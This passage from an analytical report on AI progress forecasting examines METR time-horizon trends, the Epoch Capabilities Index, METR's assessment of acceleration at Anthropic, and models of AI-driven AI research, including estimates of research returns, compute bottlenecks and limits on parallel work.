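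Version 1.1 was nearly out of date when it appeared. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from the roughly 12-hour horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and got 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That is above the top of METR's interval, but METR could neither confirm nor rule out such a figure with the tasks it had.

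METR released a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

### From a trend to a date

To forecast from this trend, one chooses a starting horizon, a doubling time and the horizon that would count as the milestone. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. At 105 days per doubling, which is between the two recent rates in version 1.1, that would take 355 days, so AI would reach one-month tasks in about March 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about two years.

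| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Time at 105 days per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 3 years | 6 years |

The choice of end point affects the forecast date as much as the growth rate does. For a one-month task, switching from the fast rate to the slow one delays the date by a year. Keeping the fast rate but requiring a year-long task also delays it by a year. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the invented example, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the fast rate.

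Nobody knows which end point is right. Engineers work on projects that last years, which suggests a long one. But they also split those projects into pieces that take a day or a week, so an AI with a one-month horizon might automate the whole job if it could split up the projects and check the pieces. However, a company would be unlikely to replace its engineers with a system that fails half the time, unless failures were easy to detect and the system could try again. These considerations can move the end point by a factor of a hundred, and testing on 16-hour tasks will not settle them.

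The starting horizon affects the forecast date less than you might expect from its wide confidence interval. A one-month task is 4.3 doublings away from 8.5 hours and 1.6 doublings away from 55 hours. At the fast rate, those doublings take 15 months and five and a half months, so a sixfold range in the horizon shifts the date by less than ten months.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

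The same reasoning applies to most criticisms of METR's statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the fast rate.

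A modelling mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March had a similarly small effect on dates. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress. It lowered older models' horizons by less, so it also flattened the slope slightly.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The recorded times for harder tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than reported.

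Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another uneven stretch of the scale, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where task difficulty for AI hardly rises. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but Fithian dropped this assumption when analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

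This probably affects the steepest trend in METR's table. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had one of an hour, so much of the growth measured since 2024 took place in the range where growth was easiest. Fithian found the relation close to linear outside this range, so the problem should not distort growth above half an hour. Forecasters would do better to fit their trend only to the newer models with horizons above that length.

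### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

The new set of tasks is an attempt to address two weaknesses, the shortage of long tasks and the fact that a computer can score nearly all the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

Long tasks take a lot of skilled work to time. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours, so a set of thirty such tasks would take 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, then within a year the tasks could be too short to measure AI progress. METR can estimate the times instead, but the forecast then depends on someone's judgement of how long each task would take.

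The other reason is that the remaining human advantages are in work that is hard to score. Developers train AI heavily on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. METR already knew that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it only had to pass automatic tests. In the new set, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so this is direct evidence that a horizon of a week on checkable tasks is not enough for a Superhuman AI Researcher. It is weaker evidence about an Automated Coder, which can leave such choices to people.

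Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader version of this criticism, using data OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own employees' work. Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best AI had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

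The comparison is less damaging than those ratios suggest. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Internal data may also include requests that no AI could fulfil, because they are too vague or need access that the AI lacks. If a fifth of requests at every length are like this, no AI can succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is practically zero however capable it is. Naam discusses this objection, but the published horizons are not enough to determine how common such requests are.

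Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's time horizon is that much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks but grows at the same rate, it will reach any given length about a year and a half later if it doubles every 105 days, and about three years later if it doubles every seven months. If it grows more slowly on real work, as Naam believes, the delay will increase over time. A forecaster who extrapolates METR's trend to an economic milestone without allowing for this gap will probably predict too early a date.

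### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the other main measure, and it does not depend on timing people. A single benchmark, or standard test, can distinguish between models only for a limited period, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

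The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model whose capability is ten points below the difficulty should score 27%, and one ten points above it should score 73%. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares a benchmark with a third model.

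The ECI covers a longer period than any of its component benchmarks because new ones can be added as old ones saturate. But the scale has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and no point on it corresponds to AGI. A forecaster using time horizons can at least argue about whether a month-long task is enough for AGI, but one using the ECI has to convert points into something else first, as Naam did.

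It is more useful for detecting whether progress is speeding up. In its April report, Epoch AI found acceleration in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. A separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, described all three best. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise rate. The three measures also share a bias, since they consist largely of programming and mathematics problems with easily checked answers.

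### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most published trends use only released models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, also used unreleased ones. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The fullest public summary of the assessment's figures is in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

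METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

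METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the apparent doubling is partly a correction of that error. The published data do not rule this out. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A forecast also depends on the shape of the acceleration, because a steeper slope brings each later milestone forward by more than the one before, whereas a single jump brings them all forward by the same amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with progress otherwise unchanged, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier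 one also fits the data quite well. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can check almost none of this. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

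In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The estimate covers one company over one year and has a wide interval, so it only weakly justifies the weight that the AI Futures Project gave it in November. However, the people at METR who saw the unredacted evidence evidently found it persuasive.

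### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

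In an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark is compatible with the October report, although it seems to give a different account. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The remark may also describe newer work than the report did. The report should count for more because only it contained measurements.

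Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right about their own pace, since they use different indices and Anthropic may rely on AI more heavily. A timeline for the first AI to reach a milestone depends mostly on the fastest developer, so a steady pace at Google DeepMind would not delay the date if Anthropic has doubled its pace. But Google DeepMind's steady pace makes it less likely that a company can double its pace just by having AI write most of its code.

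### What a doubling implies for researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if METR's estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

If larger training runs and better algorithms used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and only the algorithms now improve faster, they must improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and she assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress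 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is suggestive, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, for example, tripling algorithmic progress would take only about a fivefold increase in labour. People's impressions of how much faster they work are also an imprecise check.

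METR has begun to measure uplift by experiment. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

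That figure compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI, so it cannot confirm or refute a tenfold uplift. It comes from a pilot with one task, and a program's running time is among the easiest results to check. Repeating the experiment with each new model would give forecasters a trend in how much AI helps researchers, without anyone having to time people on month-long tasks.

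## Models in which AI speeds up AI research, and the bottleneck objection

Forecasts that extend a measured trend take the pace of progress as given. If AI does more and more of the research, that pace should change, and several groups have built models that calculate it from the supply of researchers, computation and AI labour. Forecasts can depend heavily on this change of pace. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He then expects automated research to pack so much progress into a single year that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Without that speed-up, AI could take decades longer to match experts in every field than to match AI researchers.

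### The feedback loop in its simplest form

Software quality here means how much AI work a developer gets out of a given set of chips. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research raises software quality, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling usually takes more effort than the one before. The number r is how many times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

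Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that effort per month is proportional to software quality. Doubling software quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But each doubling also doubles the effort per month, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

With r = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating. With r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

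| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never | – |
| 1 | The same | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 10 | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 7 | 13 months |

With r = 1.2, an explosion needs twenty doublings to get going. That is a millionfold improvement, and software may reach its limits before then. With r = 1.9, seven doublings, or a 128-fold improvement, are enough.

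A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress either. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight and r is 0.7. The first doubling then takes a tenth of the usual time, the eighth takes 80% of it, the ninth takes slightly longer than usual, and later ones take longer still. If doublings used to take four months, the first eight would take about 11 months instead of 32.

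### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for Epoch AI from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels and nothing else interfered.

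Ho and Whitfill point out that paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, because language models often use a technique that owes a lot to computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. They therefore also estimated r from growth rates at OpenAI. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. In natural-logarithm units, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year (a factor of three), spending on computation by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on computation, effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

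Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use rounder numbers. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. They also list an estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

So the data do not show whether the true value is above or below 1. The estimates also come from a small group of researchers. Whitfill is an author of both papers that work from growth rates, and Davidson is an author of the article by Chan and colleagues.

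### Davidson's takeoff report and GATE

Davidson modelled this feedback for Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The report starts from Cotra's method but lets AI change how soon a developer can afford the training. In the central case, training AI that can do all the cognitive work in the economy takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Training AI that can do a fifth of that work takes a ten-thousandth as much.

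Between those two points, each new system takes over more tasks, including part of the research on chips and software, so both improve faster. It also earns money, so investors pay for more chips and larger training runs, which produce the next system. Davidson gave a 50% chance that AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in under three years, and a 25% chance that this would take less than one year.

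Fast growth in inputs explains much of that speed. Even without feedback, effective compute would grow ten-thousandfold in about seven years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, and in about four years at the actual rate of 10.7-fold. The date of full automation, which was 2040 before Crox corrected the inputs, depends mostly on the 10³⁶ figure. The length of the takeoff depends mostly on the ten-thousandfold gap. Davidson had to choose both numbers by judgement because nobody had measured how the share of tasks that AI can do depends on training computation.

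Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, puts similar ideas into a model of the whole economy. Its inputs include the price of chips, the returns to hardware and software research, the effective compute needed for full automation, and how easily one kind of work can replace another. Investors divide their money between chips, research and everything else. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and chips not used for training run AI workers on those tasks. This raises economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research. The model then projects automation, investment, wages and economic growth over time.

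In GATE's basic version, investors know how profitable AI will become, so they immediately spend far more on chips than real companies have. This brings automation forward, which makes the model better for comparing assumptions than for forecasting a date. Its feedback is also largely economic, and Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software. A chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately.

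### Forethought's work on a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes feedback loops through better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Only the software loop could run its course before anyone builds a new factory. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate its size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025).

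Their model has three main inputs: how much software progress speeds up when AI takes over all the research, the value of r at that moment, and the distance to the limits of software. They used ranges of 2 to 32 times for the speed-up and 0.4 to 3.6 for r. In the model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so every explosion ends. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

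The first of those results does not require r to be above 1. In the earlier example with r = 0.7, a tenfold initial boost produced almost three years of progress in 11 months. A critic of the 60% figure should therefore examine the initial speed-up at least as closely as r. A shortage of computing power for experiments would reduce both.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model in February 2026, in about 15 hours of work, because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and its dates depended heavily on an assumption about time horizons. Kwa's model gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

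S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computation, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI can do half the tasks, the same people can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and when it can do 99%, 100 times as much. The exponents α and ζ describe how much extra labour and extra computation help, respectively, and β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

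The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. A short calculation comes close to the model's forecast:

1. Kwa puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The midpoint is 37.5%, and going from there to 99% raises ln(f / (1 − f)) from −0.5 to 4.6, a rise of 5.1.
2. In the middle of Kwa's range, a rise of one takes 2.85 natural-logarithm units of effective compute. The whole rise takes 14.6 units, or about a two-million-fold increase.
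3. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold, or by 2.56 units.
4. Dividing 14.6 by 2.56 gives 5.7 years, so AI automates 99% of AI research in September 2031.

The full model gives a median of 2032 (mid-2032 in one part of Kwa's note, late 2032 in another), partly because it assumes that growth in computation slows after 2029. The short calculation includes no speed-up from automation, yet it gives a date within about a year of that. METR's date therefore depends mostly on software and computation continuing to grow at roughly their present rates, and much less on the strength of the feedback from automation.

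Kwa assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research, that plentiful AI labour on one task cannot make up for scarce human labour on another, and that AI's judgement about which experiments to run never becomes superhuman. These assumptions push the date later. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, since the parameters are educated guesses, some of them taken from other timeline models, and Kwa could not test the model on the past because AI automated so little research before 2025.

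The guess for f is already open to challenge. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, which implies an f of about 92% in Kwa's equation. With that value, the same calculation from November 2026 reaches 99% in spring 2029. Staff may well overestimate their own speed-up, but an error of that size in f would matter more than most of the arguments about r.

### When experiments need more computation

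A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips would have to divide its existing chips among all their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If progress depends on testing ideas as well as having them, a larger workforce may spend most of its time waiting for chips.

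Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. The usual estimates of r rest on the assumption that AI can supply all research effort. If computation makes up two-thirds of that effort and only the labour grows, the relevant r is a third as large. The OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and even an estimate of 1.9 falls to 0.63. With r at 0.32, each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last, so the feedback dies out almost at once.

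In that calculation, more labour always helps a little. Economists also use a formula in which computation can cap the speed of software progress. If K is computation and L is labour, both starting at 1, that speed is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ). The further ρ is below zero, the less well labour can replace computation. The table keeps computation fixed.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
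|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson finds that if ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be enough for decades of progress in a year, whereas a maximum speed-up of two- or four-fold would not.

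The history of AI research gives a reason to doubt the low ceilings, because the ratio of labour to computation has changed by orders of magnitude and neither has become a hard limit. Davidson found this argument fairly compelling when a commenter made it, and took it as evidence that ρ is above −0.2, at least in the simple formula. The argument is weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Such experiments need more computation as the runs grow, so a company can have far more chips than before and still not have enough.

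Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour and computation are substitutes or complements. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the two became complements, which favours the bottleneck objection. The same data can therefore support either conclusion, depending on what the researcher counts as an input.

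OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year in Ho and Whitfill's data, while the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. This rough comparison suggests that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can afford has not risen much and may have fallen, though cheaper chips would narrow the gap. Yet software progress has not slowed. Researchers evidently learn a good deal from smaller runs, and Chan and colleagues note that they can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases. But nobody has seen what happens when labour multiplies while computation stops growing.

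The compute objection also changes METR's date less than one might expect, because Kwa's model already includes a severe bottleneck. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so 100 times as much labour makes research only 100^0.21, or 2.6, times as productive. The model still reaches 99% automation in 2032 because new chips keep arriving. A shortage of experiments limits how much faster progress can be than growth in the supply of chips, so it mostly lengthens the takeoff. It would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by many years only if growth in computation also slowed sharply.

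### Work that cannot happen in parallel

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a limit that would remain even with plenty of chips. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. A second factory produces a second batch of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

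The standard models have no such limit. They assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell instead sets effective research effort equal to the scarcer of two things, the researchers themselves and the technology for using them in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What follows depends on how fast that technology improves:

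- If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it improves faster than AI software in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress becomes faster but does not keep accelerating.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but it would raise the limit rather than remove it. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same blind spots. But AI researchers can also become more intelligent, which a count of researchers leaves out. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. The argument makes the timing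 of that explosion more uncertain, since hardly anyone has studied how well large teams of AI researchers work together.

Training runs are another part of research that extra workers cannot shorten. They can take three months or more, so a developer that needs a new run for every generation of AI gets about four generations a year. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. They do not know the limits of either approach.

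Some tasks may also stay with people for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Kwa's strict assumptions, if people still have to do 5% of the work, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, however many AIs do the other 95%. Halving the human share doubles the limit. An intelligence explosion therefore needs AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks, not just more copies of the same AI. Davidson and co-authors found that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could overcome this bottleneck in principle, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay with people.

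Cunningham and colleagues add that part of the computation itself can be hard for AI to improve. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using half the chips, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's chip use to zero, training still needs half as many chips as before. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up sharply for a while and then stalls.

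### Erdil's case for later dates

Erdil, who helped build GATE, combines the compute objection with a view about how much AI still has to learn. In 2025 he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. They disagreed about whether acting as a capable agent is much harder than the specialised skills AI had already acquired.

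In an interview with Patel that year, Erdil said that developers had enormously increased training computation over about a decade, and that this had given AI a few major abilities, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning. He argued that if each missing ability needs another large increase, further increases will become unaffordable before AI has all of them.

A simple example shows how this leads to timelines of decades. Suppose that two major abilities are missing and each takes a thousandfold increase in training computation. If training computation grows fivefold a year, the first ability arrives in a little over four years. By then training runs use so much of the world's chips and money that growth falls to, say, 1.4-fold a year, and the second ability takes another 20 years.

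The calculation leaves out better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that alone would cut the second wait from 20 years to under five. Erdil could answer that algorithms will improve more slowly once growth in compute slows, because researchers need large experiments to find and test them. His case for late dates therefore depends a good deal on the compute objection being right.

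Erdil and Barnett have also argued that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs rather than research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their evidence that research and development have historically accounted for only about a fifth of productivity growth. This is a reason to expect that economic growth will not speed up much until AI can do most kinds of work. It is little help in predicting when AI will automate AI research, because a company can automate research first even if automating the rest of the economy would be worth more.

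By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and expected AI considerably sooner than he had before. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively on a fixed pool of chips within three years, for example by making ten years of progress in six months. Patel summarises Erdil's view as around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, at least fifteen years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for AI-driven growth, although the two milestones are not quite the same.

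Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to quickly remove the serious weaknesses of today's systems, such as needing far more data than people do. That reply works only if automated research does accelerate, which is the point in dispute. Erdil says the evidence does not justify a high probability of an explosion, but he does not claim to have shown that one is impossible. Even a prominent sceptic of early dates now gives an explosion at least one chance in ten within three years.

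### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and that the last usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked, which took about 40 years. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, organisations have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, and those reasons remain even if AI becomes more capable.

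The figures so far are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Much of the argument doesn't apply to AI research, because an AI company can use its own systems the day they are ready. It has no customers to persuade and knows its own work better than anyone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. A forecaster can accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about hospitals and law firms and still expect an Automated Coder in 2027, though probably not transformative AI soon afterwards.

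Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by arguing that some skills can only come from real use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to expand slowly and learn from problems on the road. If organisations are slow to let AI do important work, AI will be slow to learn it. Chan and colleagues make a related point about biology, where feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive than in programming. So slow adoption could delay TED-AI as well as economic growth, even if AI research is fully automated. The length of the delay would depend on whether superhuman AI researchers could find ways for AI to learn from much less experience.

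### Measurements that would settle the dispute

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop held in July 2025, describes how some observers take the use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both camps expect the share of code that AI writes to rise, so measuring it will not change many minds.

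Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the strength of the whole loop by multiplying the return to research (about 1), the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of software efficiency on capability. The last effect is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips, the product must exceed 1, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least 1 / 6.5, or 15%, more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of what the loop needs. They think the loop has been getting stronger, but the 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity.

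Under the same formula, the loop's strength depends heavily on how research spending is divided. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effect of capability on research effort equals 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. The loop's strength would be between 1.0 and 1.95 if that share were 100%, and between 0.5 and 1.0 if half the money had to go on experiments. They found no data on the actual share. OpenAI has said that the proportion of its research computation used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but it has not said what the proportion is.

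A company's spending shows only what it believes labour and experiments are worth, so an experiment would be better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period. A combined test would hold the chips for experiments fixed and increase only the number of agents. With ten times the labour, the values in the earlier table range only from 1.8 to 3.2, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. With 100 times the labour, they range from 2 to 10. A company could run a test that large with agents, though it couldn't hire enough people to do the same.

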